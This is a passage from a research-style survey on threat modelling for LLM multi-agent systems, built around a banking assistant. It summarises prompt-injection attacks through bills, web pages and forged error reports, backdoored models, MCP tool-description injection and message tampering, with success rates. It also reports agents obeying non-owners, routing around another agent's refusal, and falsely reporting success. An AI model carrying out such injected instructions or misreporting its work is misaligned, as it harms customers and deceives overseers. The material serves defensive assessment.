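*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes a supply-chain attacker, who compromises the models, tools or frameworks that developers use to build the system. This attacker fits awkwardly into the four positions above because they start outside the system, but a tampered model would give them some control over every agent that runs on it. An assessor should probably list them separately. The survey also distinguishes a single attempt from a campaign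 over many sessions. It reports that most earlier surveys described attackers only by their goals.

### What the attacker knows

He et al. distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker acts like a regular user and knows nothing about the system's configuration or models. A white-box attacker has access to everything. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. They may guess the system's structure from what it does, since a simulated software company has predictable roles, or they may know which model runs one agent and see its inputs without knowing the rest.

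In its taxonomy of attacks on predictive models, the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains that white-box tests show how a system performs against a worst-case attacker. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have.

These labels are convenient but loose. "Acts like a regular user" describes both an attacker's position and its level of knowledge, which don't always go together. The attacker in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) knows the agent's prompt templates and tools in full but controls neither the user's request nor the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In one setting, it also doesn't know what task the user will set. The paper cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows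 how it works. This is a sensible default for a product with many users, because details of its design tend to leak.

Saying that an attacker knows "everything" is also vague. For a system in which a manager agent combines answers from several others, Wang and colleagues ask separately whether the attacker knows the honest agents' answers, the rule for combining answers, and the model that runs the manager. An attacker might know any one of these without the others, so listing what the attacker knows is more useful than labelling the attack white-box, grey-box or black-box.

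Extra knowledge does not always help the attacker much. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that information about the system or the victim made prompt injections only marginally more effective. They tested fairly generic attacks on the models of the time, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who uses the information to search for better wording.

### What the attacker wants, and which property fails

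He and colleagues sort attackers' aims into four goals and suggest how to score each:

- Harmful behaviour, such as an unauthorised payment or destructive code. A language model can judge harmful text, and test cases can check code.
- Exhausted resources, measured by output length, memory use, computing time or the number of tool calls.
- Degraded performance, measured by whatever the task already uses, such as accuracy. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.
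- Leaked private data, measured by how closely the output resembles the secret.

Yang and colleagues sort the consequences instead, into seven failures of the system. The matches in the last column are approximate.

| System-level failure | What happens | Nearest of the four goals |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Malicious influence escapes the agent or context it entered and still works elsewhere | None |
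| Independence | Agents that should supply separate evidence come to depend on one another | None |
| Group decision | An attacker changes a protected vote, consensus or other joint decision | Degraded performance |
| Goal or course of action | Interaction pushes a protected objective past an authorised limit | Harmful behaviour or degraded performance |
| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches an agent, group, service or observer that should not have it | Leaked private data |
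| Authorisation | Instructions or delegated authority take effect outside their original purpose | Harmful behaviour |
| Availability | An attack through shared resources worsens the service that others get | Exhausted resources |

Containment and independence have no counterpart among the attackers' goals because few attackers want to break them for their own sake. An attacker wants the money, and spreads text from the planner to the executor to get it. But an assessor still wants to know that the text spread, since another attacker could use the same route for a different aim.

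The two lists also differ in what they include. He and colleagues count a drop in accuracy as a malicious goal in itself, while Yang and colleagues require that it break a stated property. An attack that triples the bank's computing bill is resource exhaustion for He and colleagues, but for Yang and colleagues it is an availability failure only if it takes resources or service away from someone else. If a single agent gives a user dangerous advice with no help from the others, He and colleagues would call that harmful behaviour, but Yang and colleagues would not treat it as evidence of a multi-agent security effect.

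The second list is broader on confidentiality, covering the agents' instructions, internal messages and topology. Confidentiality can fail even when the final answer looks safe. He et al. do discuss attacks that infer a system's structure, but as a future direction rather than in the private data category.

An assessor can use both. The four goals are a quick way to ask what somebody would gain, and they are easy to explain to a manager. The seven failures are better for deciding what to watch during a test, provided each is paired with a property specific to the system. For example, "no other company learns the customer's balance" is specific enough to test, while "confidentiality" is too general.

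### The attacker's problem as a formula

He and colleagues put all these attacks into one formula, which came up earlier as a definition of what a complete analysis would have to find. They use the letter $S$ both for the component under attack and for the communication structure, and $S_{MA}$ for the whole system. Calling the attacked component $X$, and the attacker's altered version of it $x$, avoids the clash:

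$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in \Theta_X} Evaluator\big(S_{MA}[X \to x],\, Q,\, G\big)$$

The square brackets, which the original lacks, mean "the system after $x$ has replaced $X$". The rest of the formula means the same as before, so $x^{*}$ is the version in $\Theta_X$ that best serves the goal $G$. The component $X$ can be a model, an agent's instructions, a tool, a message, a communication link, a rule of trust, the environment or the query itself.

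For the biller, $X$ is the bill, and $\Theta_X$ contains every text the biller could put in the file. $G$ might be a payment to an account the customer never chose. The evaluator searches the account after the run and returns 1 if it finds such a payment and 0 if not. The same bill can produce different results on different runs, so the score should be an average over several runs. A bill that works in three runs out of ten scores 0.3.

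To fill in the formula, the assessor has to name the component, the permitted changes, the goal and the test of success. If a report omits any of these, nobody else can repeat the measurement from its description of the attack. The attacker's knowledge affects how they search for $x^{*}$. A white-box attacker may be able to calculate which changes help, while a black-box attacker has to find out by trying them.

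The formula also implies something about stronger and weaker attackers. If one attacker can make every change that another can, and more besides, then

$$\Theta_{weak} \subseteq \Theta_{strong} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{x \in \Theta_{weak}} Evaluator \;\le\; \max_{x \in \Theta_{strong}} Evaluator.$$

A system that really withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one, but one that fails against the stronger attacker might still withstand the weaker.

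The formula leaves most of the difficult judgements to the assessor, including which attackers are plausible, what resources an attack would take and whether the attackers would mind getting caught. It changes only one component at a time, but a biller with an account at the same bank could alter both a bill and a query. It also covers only one query, so it has no obvious way to represent text that an agent stores today and acts on next month.

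The choice of evaluator can also make results misleading. Suppose the secret is an account number and the evaluator measures similarity, as He and colleagues suggest for leaks. A reply that repeats the sentence around the number but gets a digit wrong might score highly, although it leaks little of use. Dong and colleagues instead check whether specific pieces of private information appear in the output or action. This check is stricter, but it could miss a number that the agent has spelled out in words.

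### A threat model for the banking assistant

Debenedetti and colleagues gave the attacker nine goals in their simulated bank, including sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Dong and colleagues' banking attacks include recurring payments to the attacker, theft of personal details and a flood of small transactions. A short threat model covering these attacks might read as follows.

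| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protected parties | The customer first, then the bank |
| Property 1 | Each request to pay a bill leads to at most one payment, to a payee the customer has saved, within a limit the customer has set |
| Property 2 | Balances and personal details reach nobody except the customer |
| Property 3 | One customer's requests do not slow or stop the service for others |
| First attacker | A biller, who starts as an outsider |
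| Controls | The text of the bill |
| Does not control | The customer's request, the agents' instructions, the tools, or any message except through what the agents copy from the bill |
| Knows | The design, the tools and the agents' instructions, but not the balance or the wording of the request |
| Persistence | Can send a new bill every month |
| Success | A payment that breaks property 1, or an account detail in anything that leaves the account |
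| Second attacker | A customer, who controls their own requests and wants other customers' data or a stoppage |
| Out of scope | Anyone who can rewrite the agents' instructions or messages directly; the bank's ordinary access controls must stop them |

Property 1 adds a limit to the earlier version, which required only that money go to payees the customer chose. The biller is one of those payees, so a bill that caused the assistant to pay the biller twice, or to pay ten times the usual amount, would not violate the earlier version. The limit matters because the biller legitimately controls the bill's contents. If a person reads an inflated bill and pays it, that is a billing dispute, but an assistant that pays without asking removes the step at which the customer would have objected.

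The "out of scope" entry needs the most justification because it is the easiest place to hide a problem. Excluding an attacker with access to the channel between the two agents is reasonable if both agents run inside the bank and no outsider can reach that channel. If the agents ran on different companies' servers, the bank would have to include that attacker.

### How a threat model goes wrong

Some published tests assume an attacker who is unlikely to exist in the system being assessed. *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, says existing tests sometimes give the attacker "too much power". Dong and colleagues include an attacker who can rewrite either agent's system prompt. At a bank, that person would need access to the internal configuration and could probably do worse than mislead a planner. If the attack succeeds, the bank learns that it should guard its configuration,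 but it learns little about what a biller can do.

Strong attackers are still useful as a bound, if the assessor labels them that way. Wang and colleagues test an attacker who sees every honest agent's answer. They concede that this may have limited applicability in practice, and use it to estimate the most harm an attacker could do. By the inequality above, good results against such an attacker would be reassuring, though not proof of safety. If the results are bad, the assessor should run a second test with a realistic attacker before anyone cancels the launch.

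Leaving out the protected property is a less obvious mistake. Suppose a tester plants a misleading note and the planner's plan grows from two steps to five, but the system still pays the right bill once. A chart of "behavioural drift" would show the change, but the change is a security failure only if the bank has promised something about the length or content of plans. Yang and colleagues also want any claim that an attack has redirected a system's goals to include a boundary past which the deviation is unauthorised.

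Finally, an assessor may treat the membership as fixed when agents can join. Of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 keep the membership fixed, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. This matters most for claims such as "the system tolerates two malicious agents out of seven". A classical guarantee for group decisions holds when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, or $f < n/3$ for $f$ faulty members out of $n$. Two out of seven satisfies it. If the attacker can register $k$ more agents, the guarantee lapses once

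$$f + k \ge \frac{n + k}{3}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k \ge \frac{n - 3f}{2}.$$

With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, one extra agent is enough to void the guarantee, although the group might still decide correctly. The real protection is whatever makes it hard to join the group.

Joining a multi-agent system may take little effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many. It cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. This shows that the number of agents is a poor measure of the number of independent participants. It does not measure attacks, because one person can run many agents for innocent reasons.

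A closed pair like the banking assistant avoids this problem while it stays closed. If the bank later lets the assistant deal with a retailer's agent through A2A, whoever controls that agent becomes a possible member attacker, and the entry "a fixed pair" is no longer correct. The Threat Modeling Manifesto favours continuous refinement over a single delivery, which for the bank means reviewing the page whenever it adds an agent, a tool or a kind of memory.

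## Methods for listing possible weaknesses

Once the bank has decided which attackers to worry about, its assessor has to list the places where one of them could succeed. People who write such a list from memory tend to include the attacks they have read about, so several authors have published procedures for making it more complete. The procedures differ mainly in whether the assessor goes through the parts of the system, the layers of technology, the routes an attack could take, or the ways agents fail.

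### Listing by part

For each part of their formula, He and colleagues work out how an attacker could alter it and what harm that would do. For the banking assistant, the result might look like this.

| Part | Possible weakness |
|---|---|
| Query | A customer words a request so that the assistant does something forbidden |
| Language models | One agent runs on a model that somebody has tampered with |
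| Role instructions | Somebody rewrites them |
| Tools | A tool returns a bill that contains instructions |
| Messages | Somebody alters the plan on its way to the executor |
| Rules of trust | The executor follows any plan it receives |
| Environment | Somebody changes the records that the agents read |

The list is quick to make, and each entry concerns something a particular person at the bank probably looks after. The threat model already excludes the rewritten instructions and the altered plan.

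The method's main drawback is that it treats the parts separately. He et al. point out that a malicious tool can affect the planner indirectly, through the executor, but their procedure doesn't require the assessor to look for such connections. They also leave out shared memory.

### Listing by layer

Layered methods give the assessor a longer checklist. The best known is MAESTRO, a seven-layer framework that Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) presents a model that also has seven layers, but different ones.

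| Layer | MAESTRO | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundation models | Foundation (the trained model) |
| 2 | Data operations | Cognitive (reasoning and plans) |
| 3 | Agent frameworks | Memory |
| 4 | Deployment and infrastructure | Tool execution |
| 5 | Evaluation and observability | Multi-agent coordination |
| 6 | Security and compliance | Ecosystem (outside tools, packages and models) |
| 7 | Agent ecosystem | Governance (logs and accountability) |

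An assessor who uses MAESTRO divides the system into layers, goes through a list of threats for each (about 50 in all), and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and alters the agent's stored data, which corrupts the next version of the model. The assessor then rates the threats, plans fixes, and monitors the system.

MAESTRO is strong on the ordinary technology around the agents. Its fifth layer, for example, includes the threat of logs exposing sensitive data, which could reveal a customer's balance even if both agents behaved perfectly. The list by He and colleagues has no obvious place for that threat. But MAESTRO has no layer for messages between agents. Huang discusses intercepted messages and false identities under architecture patterns instead, so an assessor who used only the seven layers' lists might overlook the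 planner's message to the executor.

The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, applies a general list of agent threats to multi-agent systems. According to the *Overview* of a playbook based on the guide, MAESTRO complements OWASP's list by adding analysis within and across layers. The guide illustrates this with expense processing, the agent framework ElizaOS and MCP, but the playbook's *Case Studies* page describes these as plausible scenarios, not real incidents.

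Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, identified 17 classes of threat that the guide omits or covers only partly. The ten it omits include a checking agent that inherits the power to act, agents that develop covert signals, and an attacker who splits a forbidden task among agents that each see only an acceptable piece. Some of the seven it partly covers, such as a vague plan that an executor mishandles, are usually ordinary errors. OWASP still offered version 1.0 in November 2026, so the guide presumably still has these gaps, though OWASP's newer guidance on securing agentic applications may fill some of them.

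*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and lists 48 threats. In addition to using MAESTRO's layers, it divides a transaction into five phases and compares five ways of deploying the protocol. AP2 uses digital signatures to protect a payment order once someone has signed it, but many of the threats arise earlier, when an attacker influences what the agent puts into the order. A valid signature therefore does not prove that the user wanted the purchase.

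The 2026 survey's model has a layer for memory and another for coordination, which makes it a better fit for agents. It also sorts attacks by the delay between planting something harmful and its effect:

- none, because both happen in one call to the model;
- within one session;
- across sessions, through stored memory;
- not tied to sessions, as with a hidden trigger in the model or a slow drift in behaviour.

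Seven layers and four delays make a grid of 28 cells. An assessor can check each cell, which should reveal slow attacks that a list of parts would probably miss. The survey found no published defence for seven cells, three of which contain documented attacks. One person sorted all 116 papers, so the exact counts are uncertain.

### Can a control at one layer detect an attack at another?

The survey claims that a control at one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack confined to another. If so, a bank with perfect controls at six layers would have no protection against an attack confined to the seventh.

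The argument has three conditions. The layers must have separate representations, meaning that attacks on them take different forms, such as stored memories at one layer and tool results at another. The control must be "pure", reading only material from its own layer $i$. And the attacker must introduce the harmful material only at a different layer, $j$. Let $X_i$ be what the control reads, and let $d(X_i) = 1$ mean that it raises an alarm. The proof says that the attack leaves the distribution of $X_i$ unchanged, and therefore

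$$\Pr[d(X_i)=1 \mid \text{attack}] = \Pr[d(X_i)=1 \mid \text{no attack}].$$

The equation follows if the distribution of $X_i$ stays the same, but the three conditions do not guarantee this because they restrict where the attack starts, not where its effects appear. Suppose the text of a bill enters through a tool, and the planner copies a strange account number from it into a new plan. A check that reads only the plan could catch the attack by comparing each account number with the customer's saved payees. The survey's examples include attacks that move from tools to memory and beyond.

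Requiring that the attack change nothing the control reads would repair the proof. The claim would then be true but nearly trivial, since no detector can find an attack that leaves no trace in its input. Much of the conclusion also follows from the survey's definition of a layer, which counts two attack surfaces as separate layers only if detecting an attack on one from the other would require additional instrumentation.

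The claim is even harder to accept because it covers blocking as well as detection. A payment cap, for example, checks only the amount in a tool call, but it limits the loss whether the attack began in a bill, a message or a stored note.

The survey is right that defenders can put a control in the wrong place. Two real incidents carry the same OWASP label, for insecure plugins, but the survey recommends a different control for each. In one, an email tool secretly copied messages to an outsider, and the survey recommends checking the supplier's components. In the other, a project file caused GitHub's Copilot to run an attacker's code, and the survey recommends isolating tool output. For each control, the assessor should therefore write down what input the control reads and whether the attack would change that input.

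### Listing by path

Yang and colleagues organise their list around the movement of an attack. The assessor starts with an attacker's position, follows their influence through the system, and stops at a system-level failure such as an unauthorised action. On the way, the attack crosses one or more of six interfaces:

- **Admission:** something enters the system.
- **Message transfer:** information passes between agents.
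- **State propagation:** the system stores information that affects a later step.
- **Authority transfer and action:** an agent delegates a power or uses one.
- **Collective commitment:** separate contributions become one decision.
- **Detection and intervention:** a check observes the run or steps in.

Four starting positions, 63 possible sets of interfaces and seven failures give 1,764 combinations, even ignoring the order of the interfaces. Yang and colleagues reduce these to eight paths that recur in the literature.

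| Path | What happens | In the banking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Inputs that seem acceptable alone do harm together | Two bills each contain part of an instruction |
| Propagation and persistence | Harmful influence spreads or outlives its source | Text from a bill stays in the record of earlier steps |
| Routing and roles | An attacker changes who receives what, or who does what | Somebody diverts the plan (out of scope) |
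| Coordination | Agents collude or sway a group decision | Does not apply, because there is no vote |
| Steering | Other agents or stored information push an agent off its goal | Old entries lead the planner to ignore the customer's limit |
| Leakage | Protected information reaches the wrong party | One customer's details appear in another's session |
| Delegation | An instruction gains authority as agents pass it on | An account number in a bill becomes a payment |
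| Shared resources | An attack on shared services degrades them for others | A compromised agent ties up the payment service |

This list is better than the list of parts at finding slow attacks. Suppose the bank lets the assistant keep its record of earlier steps from one month to the next. In March, a bill from one of the customer's saved payees includes false account details. The assistant makes the correct payment, but the text of the bill stays in the record even after the customer deletes the bill. In April, the customer asks the assistant to pay the same company, the planner takes the account number from the record, and the executor pays the attacker.

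The attack goes from admission through state propagation to authorised action. The published list by He and colleagues does not reveal it. The entry for tools includes a malicious bill, but an assessor who tested that entry in March would see a correct payment and might mark it as safe. Adding an entry for memory would help, but the assessor would still have to connect what one task stores with what another does. The 2026 survey's grid would probably also reveal the weakness, in the cell for memory attacks across sessions.

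Yang and colleagues derived the eight paths from published attacks, so the list cannot include a path that nobody has published. Direct evidence is also sparse for steering and shared resources. Their typical path to a stoppage starts with someone who controls an agent or the infrastructure. The bank's threat model also includes a customer who tries to stop the service by sending requests, but no typical path in their table leads from a customer to a stoppage. The assessor should therefore start from the attackers in the bank's threat model and use the eight paths as prompts.

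### Drawing an attack graph

An attack graph shows many such routes at once, with the conditions for each step. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing tool, MulVAL, to draw these graphs for agents. The assessor describes the system as a set of facts, such as which agents can exchange data, which model each one runs on and which filters are missing. Rules then combine the facts into steps. Under one rule, for example, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, runs on a model with a known weakness and lacks an input filter. The software links the steps into every route the rules allow.

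The assessor gets a map that is easy to update. If they remove a connection or add a filter, the software can show which routes disappear. This should help most in systems with too many agents to trace the routes by hand.

But the software cannot find an attack that its rules do not describe. Gandhi and colleagues wrote their rules for particular scenarios, then showed that the software could draw those scenarios for a trip planner and an email assistant. This is evidence that it can represent attacks, but not that it can find unexpected ones. Both published sets of rules start with an agent that takes the user's input. A bill that enters through a tool matches neither set, so the bank's assessor would have to write another rule.

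The list of known model weaknesses is also short, with 44 records from three papers and the team's own attacks. A new model may have no records, and readers could then mistake its empty graph for a sign of safety.

### Listing by failure mode

The remaining method starts from how groups of agents go wrong without an attacker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote it at Australia's Gradient Institute for organisations that control all of their own agents. They describe six failure modes:

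- one agent's unreliable work spreads to others;
- agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in loops;
- agents built on similar models fail on the same input;
- agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them;
- an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants;
- agents that each pursue their own objective produce a bad result overall.

The assessor works out which of these suit the system's design, then tests them in stages, each of which could cause more harm than the last. For the bank, the stages might use a simulated account, then real records with payments disabled, then payments that a person approves. At each stage, the assessor compares several kinds of evidence and considers whether the test measures what it is supposed to. This produces a set of measurements, which none of the other lists provides.

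Reid and colleagues leave the organisation to judge how severe each failure is. They also exclude hostile scenarios, so a bank that used only their method would miss the threat from the biller. But many of the errors become vulnerabilities if an attacker can cause them on purpose. If the bank added a checking agent that ran on the executor's model, both agents might misread the same layout, and a biller who discovered that layout could exploit it. An analyst who started from attackers might count the checker as a defence without considering that both agents could make the same error.

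### Ranking the entries

All these methods can produce more entries than anyone has time to test. Huang rates each entry by likelihood and impact, which is the usual approach in security. Assessors often multiply two scores from 1 to 5, but this gives a rare disaster ($1 \times 5$) the same score as a frequent nuisance ($5 \times 1$). It seems better to start with irreversible losses, such as a leak of customers' details, and rank those by likelihood.

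Aviv and colleagues scored each threat with a more elaborate system, the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System, separately for every design it applied to. Eight of the 48 threats reached the "High" band in at least one design. The bank should likewise rescore its entries if it rearranges its agents. Aviv and colleagues also asked eight raters to score threats independently, which the bank could do on a smaller scale to see how much its ranking depends on one person's judgement.

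ATAG calculates its scores, but they need care. It rates an agent by multiplying its number of connections by the success rate of known attacks on its model. The planner and the executor would therefore get the same score if they ran on the same model, although only the executor can pay. For a route, ATAG multiplies the scores along the way. With illustrative scores of 0.6 for each of three steps, that gives

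$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.216.$$

Multiplying the 0.6s gives the right probability for a route only if each step has a 0.6 chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. If the agents share a model, text that fools one may well fool the next, and the route's true probability could be much closer to 0.6. Multiplying would then underestimate how likely an attack is to succeed along the long routes that assessors use graphs to find.

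An assessor's judgement about where a system is weakest can also be wrong. In He and colleagues' test of the banking assistant, attacks that added text when the planner received the task succeeded in at least 87% of attempts. Attacks that added text to the plan as the executor received it succeeded in at most 11.4%, though an assessor might have expected the message between the agents to be the weakest point. A ranking made before testing is a guess about where to look first, and the assessor should revise it as results come in.

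### Does any method find more weaknesses?

There is little evidence either way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which produced the multi-agent guide, came first with 65.3% coverage. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no framework covers a majority of any category. It may be the average score divided by the maximum. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the published averages suggest, 65.3% is an average of 1.96, and a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%. A generative AI system produced the list of threats, and experts reviewed it. The comparison shows how well the documents match that list, not how many weaknesses people find when they use them.

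Aviv and colleagues built working demonstrations of all eight of their high-rated threats. This is good evidence that those eight belonged on the list, but not evidence about the other 40, because the eight were selected for their scores. They also compared their catalogue with one from STRIDE-GPT, a separate threat-modelling tool. Such a comparison can reveal threats missing from one list, but not threats missing from both.

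Controlled experiments have compared methods for finding threats to ordinary software. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students analysed a home-monitoring system using STRIDE, Microsoft's set of six threat categories. Some went through the system element by element and others interaction by interaction, which is roughly the difference between listing parts and following paths. Neither group was significantly more accurate or productive, but the study did not show that the methods were equivalent. The original experiment did find a significant difference in recall, the share of real threats that people find. Recall matters most for a complete list, and the replication did not measure it. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises another experiment, in which people found more threats with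 attack trees than with misuse cases, but this difference was not significant either.

A better test would give similar teams the same multi-agent system, with weaknesses planted in it, and count how many each team found per hour. Until somebody runs such a test, a bank has to choose methods by what they cover. Listing the parts takes little time, and following paths to every tool that can move money or reveal data should catch many of the connections that a list of parts leaves out. MAESTRO's lists are worth adding because they cover logs and servers, which the agent-specific methods largely ignore.

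## Weaknesses in inputs, tools, messages and delegation

In most published attacks on multi-agent systems, the attacker cannot use a powerful tool directly, so they influence an agent that reads something and, through it, an agent that can act. The attack can start with a query, a document, a model, a role instruction, a tool or a message, and having several agents changes each of these differently.

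### User queries

The simplest way to influence a system is to ask it for something. He and colleagues count malicious queries among the most common attacks by individuals. These queries work in much the same way against one agent or several, but in a multi-agent system the agent that acts may not be told who made the request, because it receives its part of the query as an instruction from the orchestrator.

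Agents are often poor at checking who is making a request, even when they can see who it is. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only when a request looked overtly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. They seem to have judged how harmful a request looked rather than whether the person had the right to make it. When the agent that deals with users makes this mistake, the agents behind it have even less information for correcting it.

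The orchestrator may still be harder to mislead than the agents behind it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 16% success rate for inputs that redefined the orchestrator's task partway through, compared with 31% for injection through messages between agents. The attacks differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Material that agents read

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether a hostile web page or file could redirect a whole system. They used the open-source frameworks AutoGen (with three ways of choosing which agent works next), CrewAI and MetaGPT, with nearly default settings. Each system could read outside material and run programs. The attacker controlled only the material, which an unsuspecting user asked the system to look at.

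The hostile content imitated an error report. The agent that read it passed it on as its own account, and the orchestrator responded by calling an agent that could run the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents fetch or produce, from metadata, the reports of progress and errors that determine what happens next. An orchestrator needs metadata to recover from genuine errors, so an attacker who can forge it can influence which agent works next.

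The researchers ran the web-page attack 60 times for each combination of model and set-up, using two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error report. The systems wrote a harmless marker at the point where they would have run the attacker's program. The last column shows how often a system ran such a program when the user simply asked it to.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Direct request |
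|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 50% |

GPT-4o never ran the program when asked directly, but did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through a web page. Most of the direct requests that succeeded were made to Gemini models.

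The paper's headline range of 45% to 64%, averaged over models, seems to contain a mistake. For the three AutoGen set-ups, the averages given for web pages match the detailed results for local files, and vice versa. Recalculating the averages from the detailed results gives a range of roughly 49% to 77%.

Triedman and colleagues regard their attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection because three older injection templates worked at most 1% of the time. But by the usual definition, any text in a web page that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is an indirect injection, whatever the text imitates. The low success rate of those three templates does not show that the systems could resist indirect injection.

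One agent's refusal did not always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. Checking that each agent refuses harmful requests would have missed both failures.

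The experiment included no defences and no comparison with a single agent using the same tools, so it can't show that using several agents caused the problem. Its models are also old, but newer ones still follow planted instructions, at least in single-agent tests. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did so in 66.2% of indirect tasks. Attacks on legal work succeeded when the planted text looked like a partner's directive in a case file. Attacks through web pages in financial tasks succeeded only 18% of the time, apparently because agents are less likely to treat web pages as authoritative. If so, attackers benefit when their text arrives in a form that agents tend to obey, such as a report from another agent.

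### Compromised models

An attacker may also tamper with a model before the developer installs it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, so ordinary tests may miss the backdoor. In a multi-agent system, the trigger could arrive in a query, a retrieved document, a tool result or a message from another agent. He and colleagues add that the agents may run on different models, in which case the damage depends on which agent uses the compromised model. At the bank, a backdoor in the executor could change a payment directly, while one in the planner would have to change it through the plan.

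Using models from several suppliers reduces one risk and increases another. Suppose each model independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor (an invented figure). If five agents run on five different models, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

If all five agents run on the same model, the chance of a backdoor is only 1%, but a backdoor would be in every agent, including any that checks the others' work. He and colleagues report no experiment on backdoors in multi-agent systems, so it is unclear which arrangement is safer in practice.

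### Role instructions

The bank's threat model excludes anyone who can rewrite the agents' instructions. This is harder to justify if some agents come from other organisations, because what those organisations write then partly determines how the agents work together. He and colleagues mention weak authentication of agent profiles and fake credentials as risks under A2A.

Role instructions can also help an attacker who cannot change them, because they often tell an agent what the other agents do and when to hand work over. Using only web pages, Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, got agents to disclose their roles, then used that information to make the agents hand a task back and forth until the run failed. The attack had no effect on a single agent because it had no other agent to hand the task to.

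This study is the closest 2026 counterpart to the experiment by Triedman and colleagues. It also used CrewAI and an attacker who controlled only outside content, but it tested newer models. Without extra protection, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it and detected it in 92% of cases. Adding security instructions reduced the success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the others only modestly. In two further attacks, aimed at passwords and login sessions, resistance depended mostly on the model, and letting the models reason first did not help.

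Malla and Siby did not try to make the agents run a program, so their results can't show whether the rates that Triedman and colleagues found have fallen. But Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 behaved very differently in their tests, so a change of model can matter a great deal.

### Tools and MCP servers

A tool can mislead an agent through its results or its description, which the agent reads before deciding whether to use the tool. In a system with several agents, the description may also reach agents that never use the tool. For example, if the bank used an outside MCP server for the executor's tools, the server's operator would also be writing text that the planner reads. MCP also lets a server request more information from the agent's side, which He and colleagues say could lead to leaks.

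The MCP specification requires some protection, but developers cannot assume their software provides it. *AgentRFC*, published in March 2026, notes that servers must sanitise their tools' output and that clients should validate it before it reaches the model. The reference software did neither at the time. MCP also lacked a way to revoke credentials when a session closed, a consent step for sensitive tools and a mandatory audit trail. These gaps may have closed since, but developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, so many systems probably had these gaps at first.

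Tool results travel back through the system as well as forward. In the banking experiment, He and colleagues also added text after the executor had finished its work, and this achieved the attacker's goal in 95.7% to 96.4% of attempts, more than at any other stage. The assistant still completed at least 81% of the legitimate tasks, so a customer might not have noticed anything wrong. However, the published figures for leaks and for harmful actions match to two decimal places, both at this stage and at the start of planning. So many exact matches between two different goals are unlikely and suggest a copying error.

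### Messages in transit

Tampering with messages requires more access than planting text in a bill, since the attacker must get between the agents. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who controlled only the messages that one agent received. The attacker knew the task but not the topology or the models. A separate language model read the intercepted messages and adjusted what it sent to the victim as the discussion went on.

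The researchers built systems in the AutoGen and Camel frameworks, with GPT-4o running every agent, including the attacker's. The agents answered multiple-choice science questions or wrote short programs. The attacker tried to make the system give a particular wrong answer, add an unrequested function to a program, or refuse to help. These are some of the success rates in AutoGen.

| Topology | Agents | Wrong biology answer | Unrequested function in code (HumanEval) | Refusal on biology questions |
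|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 6 | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 3 | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random links | 4 | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

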